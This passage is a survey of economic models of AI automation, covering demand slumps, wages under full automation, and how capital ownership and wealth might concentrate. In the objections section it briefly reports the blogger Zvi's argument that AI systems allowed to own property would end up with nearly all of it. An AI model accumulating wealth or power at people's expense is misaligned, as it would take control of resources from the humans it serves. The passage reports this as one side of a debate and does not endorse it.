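Getting from the middle column to the last one requires the central bank to set the interest rate at whatever level keeps everyone employed. Even then, workers lose at first, because their share of income drops before firms have built enough machines to raise output much. They eventually end up slightly better off than before.

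The central bank faces two obstacles. First, employers will hire everyone only if real wages fall for a while, and since firms rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. The early years would then bring inflation, not the falling prices that make debts harder to repay. Second, while firms are building machines, their demand for funds pushes up the interest rate that goes with full employment, but once the building boom ends, weak consumption lowers that rate below its starting level. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the rate eventually reaches zero and the economy gets stuck below its potential.

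This trap depends partly on their assumptions that the safe real interest rate starts at only 0.5 percent and can't go below zero. A central bank that keeps inflation at 2 percent can push the real rate to about minus 2 percent, which leaves more room to cut rates. Still, the risk is real, because interest rates in several rich countries were near zero for much of the 2010s.

AI doesn't have to replace nearly everyone to cause a slump, which is the important result for the dead economy theory. A shift of three percentage points is enough if the central bank doesn't respond or can't. Citadel Securities' long list of conditions is therefore too demanding as a test for a slump, though it may be about right for a lasting one.

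In other recent models, AI can hurt jobs or output in further ways. In one from Anthropic, displaced office workers have trouble changing occupation, since a software engineer cannot easily become an electrician. Unemployment may then stay high for a long time even while the return on capital rises. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimate that AI complements skilled workers and their equipment and still has only a small weight in production. Even so, a rise in AI's share of usage shrinks the economy in their model.

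### When owners have all they want

The economy would stall permanently only if owners neither spent nor found anything worth building. The economist Alex Imas works through this case in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, starting with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units of food, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines sit idle.

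Imas then puts numbers on a more realistic version. People spend a fixed 38 regardless of income. Workers also spend 90 percent of what they earn, and owners 20 percent. When labour's share of income is 60 percent, this additional spending comes to 62 percent of total income, and output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent, which lowers the additional spending to 23.5 percent of income. Prices fall by 30 percent, but fixed spending rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output drops to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

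Imas's own numbers don't support one of his reasons for thinking this unlikely, that labour's share would have to fall a very long way before output fell at all. If fixed spending rises only to 40, output falls as soon as labour's share drops below 57 percent. If cheaper goods raised fixed spending by half, to 57, labour's share could fall to 33 percent before output fell. If fixed spending doubled, labour's share could fall to about 6 percent. Whether output falls depends at least as much on how people respond to lower prices as on how many jobs AI takes.

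A better reason he gives is that people have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, and AI may supply more. Another is that the example leaves out investment. When Imas adds investment, set at 15 percent of output before AI, firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep the economy at its old size. If they don't, output falls to about 37. He considers investment on that scale unrealistic unless AI creates many more profitable projects.

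Replacing most human work would take an enormous quantity of chips, robots and power stations. Building them would absorb a lot of saving, which might sustain spending for a while. The danger of weak demand would be greater after the construction, which is also when interest rates fall in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation. For the stall to be permanent, people would have to keep wanting to save more than firms invest at any interest rate the central bank could reach. Governments would also have to leave factories idle and voters unemployed year after year. Imas doubts that they would, but that is a judgement about politics, which his model cannot test.

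### Less saving and less capital

Output can also fall for the opposite reason, because people save too little. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2019) models an economy in which the young work and save, and the old live on their savings. The economy produces "corn", meaning anything made with machines and software, and "prayers", meaning personal services that only people can provide. Programmers write the software. The paper then examines what happens when old code stays useful for longer. If 70 percent of it survives from one period to the next instead of none, the same number of programmers can sustain more than three times as much working code.

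The economy booms at first because code that lasts is worth more, so programmers earn and save more. Later, the accumulated code competes with new programmers and their pay falls. Some move into personal services, where pay may fall too. The young then have less to save, and the stock of capital shrinks because their savings pay for machines. In a simulation that Imas reports, where the young save 20 percent of their resources, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its original level. Capital falls by 65 percent and wages by 25 percent. If the young save 85 percent, people are permanently better off.

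Firms in Benzell and colleagues' model sell everything they make, even though they present the decline as an answer to whether people will be able to buy what smart machines produce. Output falls because firms have fewer machines, and it falls over generations because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years. Extra saving would help this economy but worsen the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

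The decline also depends on who saves. Benzell and colleagues assume that people save only out of wages, and only for their own old age. If families saved for their descendants, a shortage of capital would raise interest rates, which would encourage saving and correct the shortage. Rich owners who accumulate wealth for its own sake would have a similar effect. This model is therefore hard to combine with McGrann's picture of a few owners who hold more money than they can use.

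An earlier paper, *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), also found that low saving makes harm to later generations more likely. In some versions of its model, a small improvement in robots hurts later generations, while a large one helps them. This fits Acemoglu's concern about "so-so" automation.

Weak competition is another possible cause of falling output. Casey Barkan showed in 2024 that a more productive technology can reduce an economy's output. In Barkan's model, one firm is both the only seller and the only employer. Once AI lets the firm use capital without workers, it replaces labour, which raises its profit but lowers total production. Few real economies look like this, though some towns and industries come closer.

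### Whether firms need human customers

A single firm has little reason to keep workers in order to preserve demand, since, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas showed, its rivals bear most of the sales lost through its layoffs. Simple arithmetic suggests that owners as a group have no better reason. These points weaken one comforting reply to McGrann, that firms cannot replace everyone because they need customers.

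In the imaginary country described earlier, workers earned 60 and spent all of it, owners earned 40 and spent 40 percent of it, and firms invested 24. Suppose machines now do all the work and wages fall to zero. If investment stays at 24, output falls from 100 to 40, but owners receive all of it, the same amount as before.

The reason is that workers were only spending money that firms had paid them in wages. Sales to workers covered the wage bill, and owners' income came from what owners and firms bought. If firms raise investment to 60, output stays at 100 and owners receive all of it.

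Some owners, such as those of supermarkets, would still be ruined. Owners as a group would also lose if frightened firms cut investment. In real economies, workers also borrow and receive benefits that governments finance with debt, so firms take in more from workers than they pay in wages. Even so, the comforting reply is wrong as a general rule, because firms need buyers but those buyers don't have to be workers.

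Malandrakis was writing about owners with intelligent machines, but states could fill the same role. A government can tax owners, or borrow the savings they have no use for, to buy weapons, satellites or data centres. The companies that supply these can earn as much from one ministry as from many households.

AI systems may do much of the buying as well. In Citrini's story, software agents trade with each other in digital currencies to avoid card fees. An automated company still buys electricity, chips and repairs, even if, as the memo jokes, machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. Most purchases of this kind add nothing to GDP by themselves. Statisticians leave out goods and services that a firm uses up in production, because the price of the final product already includes them. Trades between software agents, however many, add to GDP only when they lead to something that a person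 or government uses, or to new equipment.

Spending on new equipment alone could keep such an economy growing for a long time. Suppose its machines and buildings are worth 300 and produce 100 a year without workers. Owners consume 10 and invest 90. If 15 of that replaces what wears out, the remaining 75 increases the capital stock by a quarter in one year. Output can grow at the same rate as long as land, energy and materials remain available.

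Owners would have a reason to build machines that mostly build more machines if they wanted wealth or power for its own sake. Fornaro and Wolf make a similar assumption, that rich households value holding wealth. Each owner would also have to believe that others will keep investing, because their projects provide the market for his. If that belief failed, investment would fall and the economy would slump, long after it had lost its human customers.

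## What growth models say about wages when machines can do most work

An economy that could do without workers might still pay them well. Economists can work out when it would by using growth models, which describe how output, capital and wages change over decades. In the models below, firms sell everything they make and everyone who wants a job finds one at some wage, so a fall in the need for workers leads to low pay rather than a slump. Most of the models imply that labour's share of income shrinks towards zero once machines can do everything, but they differ on whether wages also fall.

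### Tasks, displacement and "so-so" automation

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built their model of automation around tasks, such as checking an invoice or driving a van. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. According to the summary in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), automation displaces people from tasks they used to do but also raises productivity, and new tasks can create demand for workers.

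A small example shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose every task takes a fixed share of total spending, and people do tasks worth 60 percent of it. Machines then take over tasks worth 5 percent of total spending. Labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 55, which by itself would cut average pay by 8.3 percent. If the machines do the work at a tenth of the human cost, output rises by about 12 percent and average pay rises by about 3 percent. If the machines are only 10 percent cheaper than people, output rises by half a percent and average pay falls by 7.8 percent.

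Machines that are only 10 percent cheaper than people are an example of the "so-so" automation that McGrann describes. Workers do better if the machine that replaces them is very good. Carvalho (2025) recounts in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to be mostly so-so, but Carvalho himself thinks it increasingly likely that AI will go much further.

New tasks could bring labour's share back to 60 percent, and workers would then keep the whole gain in productivity. But new jobs may be made up of steps people already do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the example of "prompt engineering", which involves deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging it. People did all of these long before chatbots existed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people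 can, could also do the steps of any new job. New tasks therefore protect workers only while people remain better than machines at some of those steps.

### Why a small share can mean high wages

Another common approach leaves out individual tasks and describes the whole economy with one formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A[αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The number α sets the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily capital can replace labour.

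If A, K and L all start at 1 and α is 0.4, workers receive 60 percent of income. If capital then grows 100-fold and the elasticity is 2, ρ is one half and output rises to (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)², or about 21. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output, so it rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × 4.6, or 2.76. Wages rise 4.6-fold but fall from 60 to 13 percent of output, while owners' income rises 46-fold.

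If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.4/100 + 0.6), or about 1.7. Machines are of little use without people to work with them, so nearly all the income goes to workers.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 60% |
| 2 | 21 times | 4.6 times | 13% |
| Perfect substitutes | 41 times | Unchanged | 1.5% |

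Wages can therefore rise while labour's share of income collapses, and they aren't necessarily highest when that share is 99 percent. The table isn't a forecast, because with an elasticity of 0.5, capital would earn so little that nobody would build as much of it as the table assumes.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) report that many studies put the elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5. They estimate it at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. Those figures describe past machines, though, and AI that can do more of what people do would raise the elasticity.

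Wages can also fall in models of this type if some other input doesn't grow along with AI. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is above one, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above a higher threshold. That threshold is three if ordinary equipment earns a third of income and its quantity stays fixed. In that case, if the elasticity is between one and three, more AI raises wages but reduces workers' share of income.

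Autor and Kausik go further, claiming that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve countries they studied. They credit the falling share with about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Their theory is reasonable for competitive markets, because handing work to sufficiently productive machines can raise output by more than it cuts workers' share. The estimates are much weaker, because they depend on the units used to measure capital. The formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, in dollars. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would make the logarithm negative and change the sign of the American result. Autor and Kausik also warn that their result doesn't apply where the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, in which case wages fall.

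### When some tasks resist automation

Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, each on a different task, and AI learns to do nine of them almost for free. Output per worker can then rise tenfold, but no further until AI can do the tenth. Economists call the remaining task a weak link. Weak links slow growth and keep the people who do them scarce and well paid.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draw on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy because their products get cheap. Spending moves to whatever is essential and hard to improve. In their model, capital's share of income can therefore stay well below 100 percent even when automation is nearly complete.

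Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure how much weak links limit growth. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that if the United States had automated no further tasks after 1950, it would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth, however much the existing machines improved. Their simulations of the future depend heavily on which part of the past AI resembles. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060.

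Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Korinek and Suh model what happens to wages at that point, using tasks that are also hard to substitute for one another and that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each human one. If capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, labour stays scarce until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. After that, there are too few human tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

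The fall can be sudden, with nothing in the earlier rise in wages to signal it. In one of their illustrations, wages rise more than sixfold as automation spreads to about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by 85 percent before it reaches 91 percent, which returns them to where they started.

More capital postpones the drop in wages, because it then takes more automation to make labour plentiful again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it.

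| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Grow with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

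Jones and Tonetti's slow growth and Korinek and Suh's collapse come from similar models, which differ mainly in whether any tasks remain for people and how quickly machines take over the last ones. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the same balance. Near full automation, labour income depends on whether the tasks that need people disappear faster than AI makes people more productive at them.

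These models mostly treat the pace of automation as given, but workers may speed it up. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which people's work generates the data that later let AI do that work. Wages level off in this model because displacement cancels the increase in labour's value that better machines should bring when tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

### When machines can do everything

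An employer will pay a person no more than it costs to have AI do the same work. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of the AI substitute throughout the transition. This seems to imply that wages must fall towards zero as AI gets cheaper.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) explains why wages need not fall. Computing power is limited at any moment, so using it to do one person's job means giving up whatever else it could produce. A worker's labor is worth as much as the computing power needed to replace her. If AI becomes equally better at every task, replacing her takes less computing power, but each unit of computing power also produces more. In Restrepo's model, these changes cancel out and her wage stays the same.

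In this model, AI eventually takes over all the "bottleneck" work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, but they can't earn more than it would cost to replace them. Output then grows with the supply of computing power while wages stay flat, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

How soon that happens depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers combined, which would give the computers the processing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But the estimate for computers is several years old, and AI may do a person's job with far less computing power than a brain uses.

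Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they had produced before. If their wages in the AI economy were worth less than that output, the move would raise total output. An efficient economy has no such gains left, so they must already be earning at least as much.

The argument applies to workers as a group, and individuals can still lose a great deal. When computing power is scarce, automation is gradual and total wages rise steadily. When computing power is plentiful and only better algorithms are missing, AI takes over a task as soon as an algorithm can do it, and pay in that occupation may then drop suddenly.

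A more serious weakness is the assumption that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. A real AI-free zone would also need tools, land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Korinek and Suh's model shows how much this can matter. After the collapse, wages are no higher than in an economy with no automation, because the machines that once complemented workers can now replace them. Restrepo's floor could be just as low, since his starting economy has no computers.

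In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh had no good reason to put the low point where they did. Full automation can be good or bad for wages, depending on which simple formula is used. The table shows the results of three of Trammell's formulas, starting with one unit each of capital and labour and again multiplying capital by 100.

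| Production formula | What it describes | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Y = (√K + √L)² | Machines can work alone but still help people a little | Rise 5.5-fold |
| Y = K + L | Machines and people are interchangeable | Unchanged |
| Y = √(K + L) | Interchangeable, and crowded for lack of land or other resources | Fall by 86 percent |

Trammell disputes the common argument that wages would collapse because no one would hire a person if a robot could do the same job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. He argues that a kilowatt-hour would then produce so much that its owner could charge a high price for it, without making the worker worse off. Adding robots is like adding people, and doubling the population doesn't halve wages if the amount of equipment doubles too.

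Trammell finds one way for wages to collapse without crowding. Capital can go into tools for workers or into factories that run without them. If the factories become more productive, investors will keep only the tools that earn an equally high return. If tools and labour each receive half the income where people still work, doubling the productivity of the automated factories halves wages, unless workers or their tools also improve. This closely matches the dead economy theory, since capital moves from workers' tools to automated factories while output grows.

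Crowding depends on land, energy and minerals. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even in their business-as-usual scenario. Trammell considers crowding weak today because natural resources account for a small share of output. That share may be a poor guide to an economy full of machines, although Restrepo points out that AI could also help expand the supply of land and energy.

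According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation raises the rent on scarce resources such as land only if people end up spending less on automated goods. Suppose a household spends 50 on these goods and 50 on housing, and the price of the goods falls by 90 percent. If it buys five times as many, they cost 25, leaving 75 for housing, and rents rise. If it buys fifteen times as many, they cost 75, leaving 25 for housing, and rents fall. Higher rents would hurt tenants and benefit landowners, so the result for ordinary people depends on who owns the land as well as on wages.

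### Work that people want from people

People may want some services from a person even if a machine could provide them equally well. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) gives as examples the presence of a therapist, the origin of a handmade object, and work for which a licensed professional has to take responsibility. Demand for accountable professionals depends on laws that legislatures can change. Care workers might not receive the extra money people would pay for human care, since many are migrants or have low incomes and little bargaining power.

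Even a mild taste for human work could support wages. In an essay for the research group Forethought, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell describes a person whose well-being is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K stands here for goods made by machines and L for services that only people can provide, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points of well-being and human services only 1, so this person could live quite happily without human services. But each additional machine-made good is worth less than the one before, so the share of spending that goes to human services rises as machine-made goods become abundant. With L fixed at 1, that share is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10.

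In this example, human work is also a luxury. The first unit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as the first unit of human services, so poor people may buy only goods while the rich buy both. As everyone gets richer, spending shifts towards human services. Shifting spending towards labour-intensive public services can have a similar effect, and in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) it raises labour's share of income. For instance, moving a tenth of all spending from industries where workers receive 40 percent of income to schools and hospitals where they receive 80 percent would raise labour's share by 4 percentage points.

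Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. They doubt that all of these would last, because human judges would be hard to defend if machines were demonstrably fairer. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch.

Trammell expects the human sector to shrink as a share of the economy, partly because human services take up customers' time. A live performance uses up an evening, and the better the alternatives become, the more a person gives up by attending. Similarly, most people wouldn't go back to travelling by horse even if the rides were free, because horses are slow. Human services could then lose customers however low their prices fell, which would lower wages as well as labour's share of income.

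Another reason is that the formula holds the variety of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers, but people invented cars and telephones. Trammell points out that arts, entertainment and recreation still account for only 1.1 percent of American GDP. Even famous products lose market share to new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today. AI could invent new goods faster than people ever did.

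The comparison with singers is a little unfair, because people have invented new human services too, from professional football to psychotherapy. Singing also had to compete with farms and workshops for workers. If machines ran the farms, far more people could sing, teach or nurse. Trammell's other evidence is stronger. A study he cites by the economist Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share of income has fallen anyway, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

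Wages could still be good even if they made up a small share of income. If the economy grew a hundredfold and wages fell from 60 percent of income to 2 percent, total wages would more than triple. But Trammell acknowledges that a few star performers might collect most of that money.

Owners' tastes matter most because owners would do most of the spending. Some may compete for status by hiring people, but others would rather compete over who owns the most, and those who reinvest will hold a growing share of all wealth. Trammell thinks two such people could be enough to drive capital's share close to 100 percent. If ownership were widely spread, the many people who simply enjoy concerts and human care would have more of the money to spend on them.

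## Who would own the capital: models and simulations

Capital ownership is already very uneven. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that, of the public company shares held by American households, the wealthiest 1 percent own 54 percent, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. If income moved from wages to company profits tomorrow, most of it would go to people who are already rich. Whether the gap then kept widening would depend on differences in how much owners save and what they earn on their savings.

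### Two households over forty years

Suppose two households live entirely off their capital, one starting with $1 million and the other with $100,000. If both earn the same return and reinvest the same fraction of it, the first stays ten times as rich as the second, but fairly small differences in saving and returns change that ratio.

| After 40 years | Richer household | Poorer household | Ratio |
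|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 5% and reinvest 60% of it | $3.26 million | $326,000 | 10 |
| Both earn 5%; the richer reinvests 80%, the poorer 40% | $4.80 million | $221,000 | 22 |
| As above, but the richer earns 7% and the poorer 4% | $8.84 million | $189,000 | 47 |

Wages can stop the gap from widening. If the poorer household in the last row also saved $12,500 a year from wages, it would end up with about $880,000, and the ratio would still be ten. Most people who inherit nothing build up wealth this way. If a technology took away their wages, they would lose their means of catching up, unless transfers were large enough to save from.

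### What r > g implies

Thomas Piketty made a version of this argument famous in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. He compared r, the rate of return on capital, with g, the growth rate of the economy. If r is 5 percent and g is 2 percent, an owner who reinvests two fifths of the return grows their wealth as fast as the economy, and one who reinvests more grows it faster. In his talk *New thoughts on capital in the twenty-first century* (Amara), Piketty said that a wider gap between r and g makes wealth more concentrated, though not infinitely so.

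But r > g doesn't guarantee that the rich pull ahead. With the same numbers, an owner who spends more than three fifths of the return falls behind. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) object that wealthy families also give money away, pay taxes, invest badly and split their estates among heirs. Conversable Economist (2015) reports their finding that the largest fortunes typically halve in real terms about every 14 years and shrink by about 70 percent per generation. A fortune that earns 5 percent after inflation would have to lose more than 9 percent a year to shrink that fast. Part of the decline is probably an artefact, because lists of the richest people include many fortunes near their peak.

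An article from PBS argues that spending is the main reason wealth distributions stabilize in realistic models where the return on capital (r) exceeds the economy's growth rate (g). It also mentions that heirs multiply and "marry down". Dividing an estate between two children does little to spread wealth if each marries someone equally rich.

New fortunes can also displace old ones. The Cato Institute counts at least 60 percent of Britain's wealthiest people as self-made. It also cites a survey from the time of Piketty's book in which only 2 percent of leading economists thought r > g had been the main driver of American inequality. But replacing old fortunes with new ones needn't make the people at the top any less rich.

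### Trammell and Patel's forecast

In a December 2025 essay, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, so accumulating more machines lowered the returns on them and raised wages. Full automation would end this effect, they say, because machines would no longer need workers.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini for income would rise to 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the US figure to go above 0.75 because rich and poor hold different assets. About half the wealth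 of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to automated production. Shares would gain more, and they are less equally distributed than wealth as a whole, with a Gini above 0.9.

Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap further. When nearly all income comes from capital, the economy grows at about the rate that owners, on average, reinvest their returns, so the return on capital (r) exceeds the growth rate (g) as long as owners spend some of what they earn. An owner's share of all capital grows if he earns higher returns than other owners or reinvests more of them. Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep earning higher returns because they can buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000.

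They also expect the forces that break up fortunes to weaken. Today the founders of new companies often become richer than families with old money, but if AI systems founded the companies, the profits would go to the systems' owners. Heirs could still squander a fortune, but neither they nor their children could ever earn it back, and families would make more use of trusts that prevent such spending. Eventually almost everything would belong to people who started rich, saved most of their income and took enough risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bankrupt.

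The argument also applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could give better equipment to workers who produced little. If machines can produce without workers, that advantage disappears, and incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

### Objections to the forecast

The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises absurd. They assume that people will keep owning the capital and that everyone, including very capable AI systems, will respect their property indefinitely. If AI systems could own property, Zvi argues, they would end up with nearly all of it, and its distribution among humans would matter little.

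Zvi also reports Tom Holden's objection that inequality in consumption matters but inequality in wealth does not. An owner who reinvests everything lives no better for it, so the wealth Gini can exaggerate differences in how people live, though not in what they could buy, including political influence.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital would keep accumulating. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 percent a year for waiting, and a machine also has to earn enough to cover wear and obsolescence. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, a new machine must earn 33 percent of its price annually. Once machines are so plentiful that the next one would earn less, people stop adding to the stock. Capital's share of income might rise to 70 or 80 percent and stay there. For labour's share to approach zero while people still earned something,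 new machines would have to keep earning at least 33 percent of their price each year, however many already existed.

These numbers are even worse for owners than Albrecht suggests. Suppose capital receives 80 of every 100 in income and machines earn exactly 33 percent. Replacing lost value then takes 30 of every 33 earned, or about 73 of the 80. Owners keep about 7, while workers receive 20. However, hardware loses value that quickly only while better machines keep arriving, and better machines raise the return on the next investment. Albrecht accepts that either effect could be stronger.

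His argument is about how much income goes to capital, not which owners receive it. In his model, everyone is equally patient. If some savers were content with a 3 percent return and others wanted 5 percent, the impatient ones would start to sell once the return fell below 5 percent, and the patient ones would buy. Ownership could therefore become more concentrated even after the total stock of capital had stopped growing.

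### How automation raises the return on wealth

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, derived a formula that links capital's share of income to the concentration of wealth. In their basic model, each household builds up wealth until a "dissipation shock" wipes it out. The shock stands for the many ways in which fortunes end, such as a death after which nothing passes to the children, and it hits a fraction p of households each year. The long-run return on wealth, r, is then given by:

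r − ρ = pσα

Here ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, σ measures how much they dislike shifting consumption between years, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises α and therefore r. In simpler growth models, savers supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed return, so automation cannot raise the return permanently and more of the gain goes to workers. Moll and colleagues find that wages are more likely to stagnate or fall when owners receive part of the gain as a higher return.

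The formula also determines how unequal wealth becomes. Until a shock arrives, a household's wealth grows at the rate (r − ρ)/σ, which equals pα. The fraction of households that go t years without a shock is e^(−pt), and by then their wealth has grown by a factor of e^(pαt). The fraction whose wealth has grown at least x-fold is therefore x^(−1/α). This is a Pareto distribution, in which the richest 1 percent hold a fraction 0.01^(1−α) of all wealth.

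| Capital's share of income, after depreciation | Wealth held by the richest 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 95% | 79% |

The table applies to households with equal wages and counts the value of their future wages as part of their wealth. The basic model also produces far less inequality than really exists. Its pattern still matters for the dispute with Albrecht, because concentration rises slowly at first and very steeply near the end. An economy that stopped at 80 percent would therefore be much less unequal than one that reached 95 percent. With 30 percent depreciation, Albrecht's economy would have an α of only about 27 percent, since owners keep 7 of every 27 units of output that remain after replacing machines.

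The result does not depend on the shock rate p, which complicates Trammell and Patel's point about longer-lasting dynasties. When fortunes last longer in this model, people accumulate more capital, returns fall, and each fortune grows more slowly, so concentration stays the same for a given α. But this offset requires returns to fall as capital accumulates, and Trammell and Patel expect that to stop under full automation.

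Moll and colleagues added risky investments to their model to get realistic levels of inequality, then simulated the automation of routine American jobs since 1980. In the simulation, low and middle wages fell, and their measure of income inequality at the top rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about three quarters of the increase in the data. If all incomes followed a Pareto distribution, this would raise the top 1 percent's share of income from 12 percent to 20 percent. Their estimate of automation's effect is on the high side, because they chose the amount of automation that would explain the whole fall in labour's share of income. Other economists attribute much of that fall to housing and market power.

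Moll and colleagues estimate that the return investors earn on everything they own rose by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points during the same decades. Interest rates on government debt fell over that period, which seems to contradict a theory of rising returns, but they reply that the overall return is the one that matters.

AI threatens different jobs from earlier automation. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), adapts the same model to Britain. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. In the paper's main simulation, the Gini for wages falls by 1.7 points on a scale of 100, while the Gini for wealth rises by 7.2. Many high earners lose pay but gain from higher returns on their shares. If AI makes professionals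 more productive instead of just replacing them, wage inequality falls less and may not fall at all, but wealth inequality still rises substantially.

The overlap between high earners and owners also affects total spending. Chen considers displacing well-paid workers especially dangerous for demand because they do so much of the spending, but Rockall and colleagues' data suggest that many of them have assets they could spend from. Young professionals with large mortgages may have far fewer.

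### Wenger's interactive model

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, had Claude, Anthropic's AI system, build a model of how competition and redistribution would work together in an economy with artificial general intelligence. Readers can adjust the model with sliders. In Continuations' *Modeling The AGI Economy*, he warns that it is "entirely vibe coded and may be buggy", meaning that the AI wrote the program with little human checking. The model is also uncalibrated, so its numbers don't represent any real economy. Claude also surveyed the earlier research, and its summary credits Rockall and colleagues' paper to the wrong people.

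The model divides households into ten groups by wealth and runs for 40 periods. Machines do 30 percent of tasks at the start and take over more along an S-shaped curve, up to a level the user chooses. Richer households save a larger share of their income, and their savings become capital that earns income in the next period.

N identical firms make the goods and compete by choosing how much to produce. The fewer the firms, the further prices stay above costs. For example, if a 1 percent rise in prices reduced sales by 2 percent, prices would be a third above costs with two firms, but less than 2 percent above costs with thirty.

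Redistribution works through a negative income tax:

y_net = (1 − t)y + tȳ

Each household pays the same percentage of its income in tax and receives that percentage of the average income. With a tax of 40 percent and an average income of $50,000, a household that earns $10,000 ends up with $26,000, and one that earns $200,000 ends up with $140,000. Wenger describes four preset scenarios, all with high automation.

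| Preset | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dystopia | Two firms, no redistribution | Output soars, but the poorest tenth can buy less than before |
| Competition Only | Thirty firms, no redistribution | Prices fall sharply and the poorest tenth do better than in the dystopia, but wealth keeps concentrating |
| Redistribution Only | Two firms, 40 percent tax | Incomes become more equal, but prices stay high |
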